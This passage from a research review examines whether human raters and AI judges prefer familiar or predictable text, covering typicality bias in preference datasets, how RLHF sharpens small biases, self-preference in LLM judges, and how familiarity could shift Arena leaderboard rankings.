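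A blind comparison therefore doesn't remove the effects of mere exposure and fluency, and it might even strengthen the effect of exposure. De Zilva and colleagues cite an experiment in which that effect shrank when participants learned that they had seen all the items before, presumably because they then discounted the feeling of familiarity. A rater who doesn't know that an answer comes from their usual assistant has less reason to discount that feeling.

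### Liking or irritation?

The research supports opposite predictions for AI answers, depending on how many someone has read. After a few dozen answers from one assistant, a reader should like its style slightly more than an equally good but unfamiliar one. That liking may have peaked and begun to fall in someone who has read thousands, and they may be irritated by an opening compliment or a favourite phrase that appears several times a day.

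The same person could tire of some parts of a style and still like others, because the parts repeat at different rates. A stock phrase comes back word for word and is easy to notice, while paragraph length and general vocabulary vary between answers and get little attention from most readers. Heavy users therefore seem likely to tire of the phrases first while still finding the layout comfortable. No experiment described here tested this, and most used items far simpler than a page of prose.

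Usage records alone would not show whether exposure makes people like an assistant's style, because people who already like the style use the assistant more. A researcher would have to assign exposure at random. One group might read 10 answers in a given style over several weeks, another 100 and another 1,000, with the same underlying content for everyone. Each participant would then choose between unlabelled pairs of answers that made the same points, one in the familiar style and one in a style new to everybody. If the familiar style won more often as exposure grew and then levelled off, Zajonc's logarithmic curve would fit. If it won less often among the people who had read the most, the upside-down U would fit better. Repeating the comparison with the stock phrases edited out would show whether they caused the decline.

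The style that is new to everybody helps separate the effect of repeated exposure from other changes in taste. If people gradually accept fewer answers from a frozen model (one that is no longer updated), they may be tired of its habits, or better models may have raised their standards. Boredom should lower ratings only of the style they have been reading, while higher standards should lower ratings of both styles.

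## Do the raters who label training data prefer familiar text?

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on the people who label training data. Researchers have instead looked for signs of familiarity bias in existing labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper mainly about a way of prompting models to give more varied answers. They argue that chatbots repeat themselves partly because raters prefer conventional text, and cite mere exposure and processing fluency among the likely reasons.

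### Measuring typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues used a base model to measure how conventional an answer is. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, not on human preferences. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. An answer made up of likely tokens counts as typical.

They then assumed that a rater's score for an answer has this form:

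r = r_true + α log π_ref + noise

Here r_true is the answer's actual usefulness, and π_ref is the probability the base model gives to the answer after the prompt. The weight α measures typicality bias and is zero if predictability makes no difference to the score. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful answers tends to score higher.

Estimating α therefore requires pairs of equally useful answers. Zhang and colleagues took them from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score. They treated correctness as the measure of true usefulness and counted the answer with the higher helpfulness score as the winner. The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two answers. This leaves the Bradley–Terry formula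 with α × ℓ as each answer's strength, where ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Estimates this far from zero would be very unlikely if α were zero.

In these pairs, one standard deviation of the gap in ℓ is about 0.6, which means that one answer's tokens were on average about 1.8 times as probable as the other's. With a gap of that size, the more predictable answer would get the higher helpfulness score 59% or 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report an effect of 17 to 19 percentage points because they compare an answer that is one standard deviation more predictable than its rival with one that is one standard deviation less predictable.

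They also ran the analysis on all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness. The estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, but the answers in these pairs differed about twice as much in predictability. A one-standard-deviation gap therefore had a larger effect. With that gap, the more predictable of two equally correct answers would win about 64% of the time.

The theory's equation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which falls with every extra token, whereas the regression estimates use the average log-probability per token. The figure of 0.57 therefore can't be used directly in a formula for how α changes a trained model.

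### Other datasets

Most preference datasets have no separate correctness scores, so Zhang and colleagues used a simpler measure for four more of them. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often a base model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the other one. They did this with five base models, so the table shows ranges.

| Dataset | Who judged the answers | How often the preferred answer was more predictable |
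|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6% to 56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture of sources | 58.8% to 61.7% |

With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the lowest figure for summaries could be due to chance. The other figures are all above 50%, but this measure does not control for correctness. If accurate answers also tend to be predictable, raters who care only about accuracy would produce the same pattern.

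Zhang and colleagues present all four datasets as evidence about human raters, but GPT-4 labeled one of them, UltraFeedback. This makes the UltraFeedback result harder to explain by human psychology. GPT-4 may have learned a human preference for conventional text from its training, or both people and GPT-4 may choose predictable answers because those answers are better.

### Is predictable text better text?

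Two answers can be equally correct without being equally useful. Suppose someone asks how to reset a router. One answer gives the steps in order, and the other gives them out of order and leaves out how long to hold the button. Nothing in the second answer is false, so a rater might give both the same correctness score. The first would probably be more predictable to a base model, because instructions usually come in order, and a rater who found it more helpful would be right.

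The base model also gives higher probability to answers that address the prompt, so predictability partly measures relevance. Length could matter too, since later words in a long text are usually easier to predict from the earlier ones, and raters tend to prefer longer answers. The regressions on HelpSteer did not control for length.

The correctness scores could also hide some of the bias. Reber and Schwarz found that people judged statements true more often when the print was easy to read. If familiar wording has a similar effect, raters would score it higher on correctness as well as helpfulness, and matching the answers on correctness would remove part of the effect that Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure.

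These problems bias the estimate in different directions, and the data don't show which matters most. The result is good evidence that raters reward predictable text, but it doesn't establish that familiarity is the reason. To test that, a researcher would need pairs of answers with the same content, length, organisation and clarity, one in common wording and the other in less common wording.

### Predictable to whom?

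A base model has learned from far more text than any person could read, and from a different mix. Legal phrasing may be routine for a lawyer and strange to a nurse, but a base model gives it the same probability for both. Zhang and colleagues estimated a single α for all the raters together, so their result doesn't show whether people prefer the kind of text they have personally read most.

It is even weaker evidence of loyalty to an assistant, because assistants' writing differs from ordinary text. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing (NLP). They had GPT-6 Sol write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 real papers from 2019. GPT-6 Sol used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words, 18 times as often as the real papers, which used it 0.11 times.

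A daily GPT-6 Sol user would be used to that habit, but a base model trained mostly on human writing would predict the phrase less often than GPT-6 Sol uses it. If the user came to like the phrase, they would favour text that is slightly less typical by Zhang and colleagues' measure. Typicality bias could therefore reduce raters' preference for an assistant's mannerisms while familiarity with the assistant increased it. The two effects will be harder to separate as the web text used to train base models includes more AI writing.

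### Common words and stock phrases

If raters prefer familiar text, reward models might score it higher, since developers train them to predict raters' choices. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten publicly available reward models score every token in its vocabulary (up to about 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

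Words that are more common in English tended to score higher, a relationship that was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But common English words also tend to be more positive, which would make them better answers to the "best" and "greatest" questions. When Christian and colleagues controlled for each word's emotional tone, the effect of frequency was significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst".

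Christian and colleagues compare this pattern to the mere exposure effect, but they suspect a different cause. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned which words are common, and some of that knowledge may affect the scores. In that case, common words could score higher even if no rater preferred them. The effect is also far from overwhelming. The smallest of the ten models scored "HOPE" and "JOY" below "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

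Zamaraeva and colleagues looked more directly at human choices, using HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, both labelled by people. Answers that contained "rather than" had 37% higher odds of winning in HelpSteer2 and 24% higher odds in HelpSteer3 than answers that did not. They adjusted only for length, so those answers may have been better in other ways, since a writer who draws careful distinctions will probably use the phrase more.

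Yet the same phrase can irritate people who read a lot of it. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" from research papers, without knowing which papers they came from. They found about a tenth of the uses from 2026 annoying and almost none of those from 2019. One of them felt that the phrase grew more annoying the more they saw it, which would fit Montoya and colleagues' finding that liking falls after many exposures.

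That person's labels do not support the impression. They marked 6% of the first fifth of the items as annoying and 8% of the last fifth, with no overall trend. The other researcher's share rose from 5% to 9%, a change small enough to be chance. Both knew what the study was about and had presumably read many AI-assisted papers before they started, so any change in their feelings may have happened earlier.

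Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that comparing answers in pairs hides irritation at repeated phrases. A rater who sees "rather than" once in a short answer may take it as a sign of care, and the label can't record how a reader will feel on seeing it for the fiftieth time. If so, preference data would tend to favor habits that regular users later complain about, which is the opposite of a bias toward the model they already have.

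### Judgments made on the spot

Familiarity has more influence when a rater has no firm opinion, and many raters may not have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in which one person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They used PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of AI answers by people in many countries. In 44 cases the person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, with an average gap of 35.

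One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common unstable ratings are.

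In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. Some raters may have seen a real difference in the wording. For example, one of the two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls included "ignoring alarms", while the other included suppressing automatic shutdown.

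To test whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each rater's scores varied across prompts on one subject, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts the same person had rated. They then simulated panels of five raters and labeled each prompt harmful or not by majority vote. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the two groups' scores differed by more than random error.

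There are reasons for some caution about the 18.6% figure. The measure may count raters as inconsistent when they carefully score mild privacy requests differently from serious ones. With panels of only five, any change in who can serve will also flip some close decisions. In the simulations, 17 prompts changed label when the panels contained only the more consistent half of the raters, but 11 also changed when they contained only the less consistent half. The raters were also judging how harmful prompts were, which is a different task from choosing the better of two answers.

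Unstable judgments still matter here because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a given boost in strength changes the win rate most when two answers are evenly matched. If familiarity adds 0.2 to an answer's strength s, its win rate rises from 50% to 55% in an even comparison, but only from 90% to about 92% when the answer is already clearly better.

Raters without an opinion still have to choose an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues describe such people as forming a preference from whatever stands out at that moment. Raters can tell right away how easy an answer is to read, so this may influence their choice.

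None of this evidence shows that familiarity influenced the unstable ratings. The repeated ratings in PRISM could provide a small test. If mere exposure affects ratings, people should tend to score the same answer higher the second time they see it.

Stress could similarly influence weak opinions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters who work under sustained strain may start to reward different answers, and that colleagues under the same conditions may shift in the same direction. They propose a way to test this but have not done so.

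### Do experienced users rate answers differently?

If familiarity with AI writing shapes ratings, people who use chatbots every day should judge answers differently from people who have barely tried one. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, has the data needed for a first comparison. In late 2023, the researchers asked 1,500 people how familiar they were with AI language models and how often they used them. Of these people, 28% were very familiar with the models, 61% somewhat familiar and 10% not familiar at all. 1,396 of them then had conversations in which up to four models answered their opening prompt, and they rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

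No published analysis seems to have used these records to test whether experienced users prefer more familiar text. The closest is *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which examined, as an exploratory question, whether experience with language models changes how well people's ratings match the priorities they had stated beforehand. People could become better at predicting their own ratings without developing a stronger preference for a familiar style.

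Their other results suggest that asking raters for their reasons would not settle whether they prefer familiar text. Ratings were related at least as strongly to length, formatting and the language of refusals as to the researchers' text measures of the qualities people had said they cared about. The reasons people gave for a choice reflected their impressions of the answer more than its measurable features. A rater who liked a familiar layout might therefore report that the answer was helpful, much as the people in Eidelman's chocolate experiment attributed their preference to the taste.

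A person's past ratings are little help in predicting their next choice. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everybody's ratings improved them by 1.11. If raters differed greatly because each was used to a different assistant, their past ratings should have helped more.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar when 530 PRISM participants returned two years later for a blind comparison. Participants preferred models trained on PRISM ratings to a generic model, but training that took account of each person's own ratings gave only a marginal gain over training on everyone's.

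These results are evidence against large differences in taste between raters, whatever their cause. The evidence is limited because the typical participant held only six conversations, too few to measure one person's preferences well. The results also do not rule out a familiarity bias that most raters share. Many of the people who had used a chatbot by late 2023 had probably used ChatGPT, and the pooled ratings would include any shared preference for its style.

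PRISM-X recorded participants' use of AI a second time, so researchers could check whether the people whose use grew most also changed most in which answers they preferred. That would be fairer than comparing heavy users with light ones, who probably also differ in age, occupation and the questions they ask. But the models had changed between the two studies, so a shift in ratings could have several causes. The researchers had also told the original models to stay within 50 words, which left little room for their usual layout and habits.

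## What happens when models and AI judges learn from those labels?

A bias that changes only a few percent of labels can change a trained model much more, because training moves the model toward whatever scores highest, even when the margin is small.

### How training sharpens a small bias

RLHF rarely pursues the score without limit, because a model that did so could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

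average of [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The average is over the answers that the model in training writes. A small β means a weak penalty, so the model can move further from the starting model.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The quantity in square brackets must then be the same for every answer, which gives

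π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Zhang and colleagues combined this known result with their formula for a rater's score, r = r_true + α log π_ref + noise. The noise cancels again, and the typicality term becomes an extra power of π_ref:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have no typicality bias, α is 0 and γ is 1, so equally useful answers keep their original relative probabilities. A positive α raises γ above 1, which increases the probability of the initially more likely answer relative to the other.

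Suppose the starting model chooses between two equally good answers and gives one of them 60% of the time. With α = 0.57, raters would pick that likelier answer about 56% of the time. If β is 1, then γ is 1.57, the odds of the likelier answer rise from 1.5 to 1.5^1.57 ≈ 1.9, and the trained model gives it about 65% of the time. If β is 0.1, then γ is 6.7, the odds rise to about 15, and the trained model gives it about 94% of the time.

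These numbers are only illustrative, because the estimate of 0.57 is per token and the formula is for whole answers, so the two match only for one-token answers. Two 100-token answers with starting probabilities in the ratio 60 to 40 would be almost equally predictable per token, and even with β at 0.1 the likelier one would rise only from 60% to about 60.6%. Long answers usually differ by much more. For the typical gap in the HelpSteer pairs, the bias would multiply the odds for the more predictable answer by about 1.4 with β at 1, and by about 30 with β at 0.1.

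### Narrow models from accurate labels

The training objective can also narrow a model's answers even when the labels are unbiased. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) first considered training without a penalty in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, an accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher. The model being trained then earns the highest average score by giving the first answer every time.

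Adding the usual penalty prevents this but causes a different distortion. When β is 1, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the starting model's odds. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee to tea as a suggested drink. If the starting model suggests coffee 60% of the time, the trained model will suggest it 78% of the time. If the starting model suggests it only 10% of the time, the trained model will suggest it about 21% of the time, even though most people prefer it. The penalty pulls answers toward the starting model's habits, whether or not the majority prefers them. A company that trained a new version from its current model would therefore carry over some of that model's habits, even if its raters had no attachment to them.

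In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. In their experiments with two small models, the starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one of two sampled answers, possibly because longer answers are far less probable. The reward models' preferences were more even. Replacing the usual penalty with a term that encourages variety reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. The labels had not changed, so the original objective must have caused part of the mismatch.

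Matching raters' preferences more closely isn't always desirable. If 30% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, the model shouldn't give that answer 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues limit their goal of matching preferences to questions without a single correct answer.

The two explanations fit in one equation for a pair of answers:

log-odds after training = γ × log-odds before training + (difference in r_true) / β

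The table applies it to a starting model that gives the more likely of two answers 60% of the time. "Real preference" means what raters would choose without typicality bias, and α is again 0.57.

| Raters' real preference | Typicality bias in the labels | Share of the likelier answer, β = 1 | Share of the likelier answer, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 60% | 60% |
| None | Yes | 65% | 94% |
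| 55% prefer the likelier answer | No | 65% | 92% |
| 55% prefer the likelier answer | Yes | 70% | 99% |
| 55% prefer the less likely answer | No | 55% | 17% |
| 55% prefer the less likely answer | Yes | 61% | 67% |

When the penalty is weak, a slight real preference narrows the model's range of answers almost as much as the bias does (92% versus 94%), so a narrow range is poor evidence that raters are biased. The bias does the most harm when people slightly prefer the less likely answer. The trained model would give that answer 83% of the time without the bias, but only 33% with it.

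Zhang and colleagues also measured how much variety a model lost at each stage of training. They had versions of Tulu 3, an openly released model, write poems, and scored how much poems from the same prompt differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

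DPO removed about half the remaining variety, as expected under both explanations. But the larger drop came earlier, at a stage that uses no comparisons between answers, so preference labels can't have caused it. The people or models that wrote the examples for that stage may have favoured conventional text too, however. Asking the DPO version for several poems, with a probability for each, recovered much of the variety and raised the score to about 30%.

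### Do AI judges favour familiar text?

Developers often replace human raters with AI judges, language models that compare or score answers, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. If a judge rates writing like its own more highly, models trained on its labels could learn to write that way.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested eight early chatbots as judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena that already had human votes. The answers carried no names. When people had preferred GPT-4's answer to a rival's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they had preferred the rival's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. For example, when a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-3.5 simply gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. However, three of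 the eight judges underrated their own answers.

The researchers suspected that judges were responding to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Text that is familiar to a model has low perplexity, and the model's own answers usually do too. The researchers could calculate perplexity for six of the eight judges. For four of those, low perplexity raised an answer's chance of winning more than it did with human voters, and it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself.

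That suggests that self-preference is partly a preference for predictable text, but the explanation has gaps. Wataoka and colleagues could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference. One of the four judges that favoured predictable text also underrated its own answers. In comparisons between answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log perplexity, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at equal perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

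Some apparent self-preference may come from uncertainty. A judge that could not solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong answer, and so sometimes choose its own by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing a judge's wrong or inferior answer with a similarly poor one from another model. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being the better answer, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

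This is strong evidence that earlier tests exaggerated judges' favouritism toward their own answers, but weaker evidence against a preference for familiar text. If the other models' poor answers were as predictable to the judge as its own, the comparison would have removed the effect of predictability along with the confusion.

Confusion cannot easily explain the results of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 positions (GPT-5.6 Sol). A confused judge would tend to rank answers closer to the middle. Claude Opus 5's answers had the best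 average rank, so confusion would have led it to rank them lower than the other judges did. Instead, it ranked them almost one position higher.

Hiding the names did not reduce the bias. On the same 200 questions, it was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so the judges must have been responding to something in the answers. They could have been favoring predictable wording, but Ansari and colleagues did not measure predictability. A model could also apply the same standards when judging as when writing. If those standards include thorough citation, for example, it would probably both cite sources and reward answers that do. The physicians' review is incomplete, so it isn't yet clear whether a judge or its rivals came closer to a doctor's opinion.

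In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. A simple classifier could identify the model from its choices about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet blind self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

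Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, since each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But every sentence came from the same list, so no model could favour its own phrasing. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a preference for familiar ideas than against a preference for familiar wording.

### Model names and AI judges

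Names affected the medical judges very little, but labels had clear effects in other tests. Chae and colleagues told a judge that identical selections were either its own or another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not it was true. When they repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised novelty scores but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

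AI judges sometimes choose their own writing less often when it carries their real name. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged 30 blog posts that the three had written. Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45% of the time without names, but 11% of the time when the names were visible and correct. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under their true name and 18% when they carried Gemini's. The sample was small, but if familiarity with their own names were the main influence on the judges, Gemini should have chosen its own posts more often when they carried its name. The models' reputations in the judges' training text may better explain the results.

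### Does training strengthen the preference?

If training on preference labels makes models write more predictably, it might also make them reward predictable writing when they act as judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of small open models. In each family, the base model and each later version wrote short stories, then judged pairs of stories by the other family.

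The trained versions wrote more predictable stories. Average surprisal per token, measured with a base model from the other family, was 7% to 9% lower for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr. Their judging hardly changed, and no trained version's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point after the researchers adjusted for length. With only ten writing prompts, the researchers could not rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

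This result is compatible with that of Wataoka and colleagues. A judge may acquire a preference for predictable text when it first learns to predict text, before it is trained on preference labels. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred the more predictable story, although Zephyr's did not. Larger models, or judges evaluating text from their own model family, might also behave differently.

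The trained judges did develop other biases. When judging which story was more creative, they gave more weight to length than the base models did. One judge chose a version of a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to create pairs of equally good stories that differed in predictability, but could not do so reliably. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Several of the less predictable stories contradicted themselves. AI judges and human raters who favour predictable text may therefore often be choosing the better story.

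Their measurements also suggest that preference training may do more to give a model a persona than to make its text more typical. Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all the gain in how predictable the stories were to an outside model, and DPO added nothing to it. But DPO made the stories more predictable to the family's own fully trained model, compared with its base model. Part of this effect came from a general chatbot style that the two families shared, and the rest was specific to each family.

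### A possible feedback loop

Models trained on labels that favour a style could adopt it. People and AI judges would then see that style more often, and if exposure increased their preference for it, the next set of labels would favour it more strongly. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Raters' labels favour predictable text | Several datasets show this, but the cause is uncertain |
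| Training on preference labels narrows a model's writing | Comparisons between training stages show this, but much of the narrowing comes earlier |
| People read more text in the model's style | Very likely for regular users |
| Exposure makes people's later labels favour that style | Indirect, from experiments with words, logos and faces; irritation could reverse the effect |
| Training makes AI judges favour predictable text more | A test of two small model families found no clear increase |
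| AI judges' labels favour their own model's answers | The medical study shows this clearly; other tests suggest that much of the effect is confusion |

The fourth step would complete the feedback loop for human raters, and the earlier example shows why that matters. Suppose a company trains five models in a row, each starting from the one before, with β at 1. If raters keep their original tastes, the probability of the likelier of the two equally good answers rises from 60% to about 83%. If their idea of typical text shifts each time to match the latest model, it rises to about 98%.

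Successive models could sound increasingly similar because raters grow used to the style, or because the same small bias affects every round while raters' taste stays the same. The trend alone therefore wouldn't show that raters had grown used to the style.

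## How far could familiarity shift a leaderboard?

The ranking formula gives each model one strength score, s, and has no place for a voter who leans toward a style they are used to. An extra term can represent that voter:

log-odds that the new model beats the old one = s_new − s_old − φ × f

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The variable f is 1 for a voter used to the old model's style and 0 for everyone else, and φ (phi) is the strength of the familiarity bias. The values of φ below are assumptions chosen to show what such a bias would do.

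### A better model that loses

Suppose neutral voters choose the new model 54% of the time. Its odds are 0.54/0.46, so the gap in s is about 0.16. If φ is 0.3, the log-odds among familiar voters are 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14, and they choose the new model only 46.5% of the time. If 60% of voters are familiar with the old style, the new model's overall win rate is

0.6 × 46.5% + 0.4 × 54% = 49.5%

The model that neutral voters prefer loses narrowly, as its lead of 28 Elo points becomes a deficit of about 3. The table shows the overall win rate under other assumptions.

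| φ | Win rate among familiar voters | 30% of voters familiar | 60% familiar | 90% familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.8% | 53.6% | 53.3% | 52.9% |
| 0.1 | 51.5% | 53.3% | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| 0.2 | 49.0% | 52.5% | 51.0% | 49.5% |
| 0.3 | 46.5% | 51.8% | 49.5% | 47.3% |

If φ is below 0.16, the better model wins no matter how many voters are familiar with its rival. If φ is 0.2, the better model loses only if more than about 80% of voters are familiar with the rival, and if φ is 0.3, only if more than about 53% are.

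A φ of 0.3 is probably near the top of the plausible range. It would make people choose the familiar one of two equally good answers 57% of the time. Students chose the familiar logo slightly more often than that in the lecture-slide experiment, but they had almost no other information to base their choice on. A φ of 0.1 would still lower the new model's rating by about 10 Elo points if 60% of voters were familiar with the old one. For small biases, the loss in Elo points is roughly 174 × φ × the share of voters familiar with the old model.

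Familiarity would hide a lead more easily than it would reverse one. Counting only votes between the two models, a 54% win rate could be distinguished from an even split after about 600 votes, while a 49.5% win rate would take nearly 40,000. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst positions the margins of error allow. The two models' spreads would probably overlap, and a reader would conclude that the new model was no improvement.

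### When the bias cancels

Voters may be used to both models, so a more general formula gives each model its own f:

log-odds that i beats j = (s_i − s_j) + φ × (f_i − f_j)

The last term is zero for a voter who is equally used to both styles, whether from using both models or neither. Opposite biases can also cancel across voters. If half the voters are used only to the old model and half only to the new one, the new model's win rate with φ at 0.3 is 53.9%, almost the same as without any bias. Bias remains when many more voters are used to one model than to the other, as when a popular assistant is compared with a new one.

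Randomising which answer appears on the left does not remove the bias either. It balances out a preference for one side of the screen, because each model appears there about half the time, but voters can favour a familiar style on either side. Arena's reweighting of votes doesn't help, because it corrects only for how often each pair of models is compared.

A new model that keeps its maker's style could inherit part of the advantage. If its style is close enough to the old model's that f_new is 0.7 for familiar voters, the penalty falls from 0.3 to 0.09, and the overall win rate in the example rises from 49.5% to 52.7%. An equally good model from another company, with a style new to everyone, would stay at 49.5%.

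Models from the same company write alike. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly pairs of models worded their answers to the same prompts on Arena. Versions of the same model were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more similar than the average pair, while models of different generations from one company were only 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations more similar. A minor update would therefore inherit more of any advantage from familiarity than a new generation would.

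### Why more votes cannot reveal φ

If every voter is used to the old model, f is always 1 and the win rate depends on s_old and φ only through their sum. A 46.5% win rate for the new model is then equally consistent with a better new model facing a bias of 0.3, two equally good models and a bias of 0.14, or an old model that is better by 0.14 and no bias. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because with more votes we could estimate the sum more precisely but never tell how much of it is φ.

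Adding other opponents does not remove the effect of familiarity. A model that everyone is used to gets the same bonus, φ, against every unfamiliar opponent, so the fitting procedure adds φ to its score. The ranking would still predict votes well, so a good fit would not be evidence that voters were unbiased.

If familiarity varied between voters and the data recorded it, comparing familiar voters with neutral ones would help to estimate φ. In the example, the log-odds are 0.16 for neutral voters and −0.14 for familiar ones, and the difference is φ. But Arena's votes are a poor source for this comparison. The main fields that LMArena (2025) lists for its public release of about 140,000 conversations cover the text, the winner, the type of prompt, and length and formatting, and none of them records which assistant the voter normally uses.

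Even with such a record, some or all of the 0.30 could be a taste that voters already had when they chose their assistant.

### Style control

The closest existing correction is style control, which adds length and formatting to the ranking formula so that their effect on votes is estimated separately. LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced it in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* gives the regression, which amounts to

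log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z terms are differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. LMSYS first divided each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, so an extra 20 tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then put the terms on a common scale and estimated the γ coefficients together with the models' scores.

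Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit on the length scale would raise a model's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists tend to be longer.

These adjustments changed some ranks in 2024 considerably:

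| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

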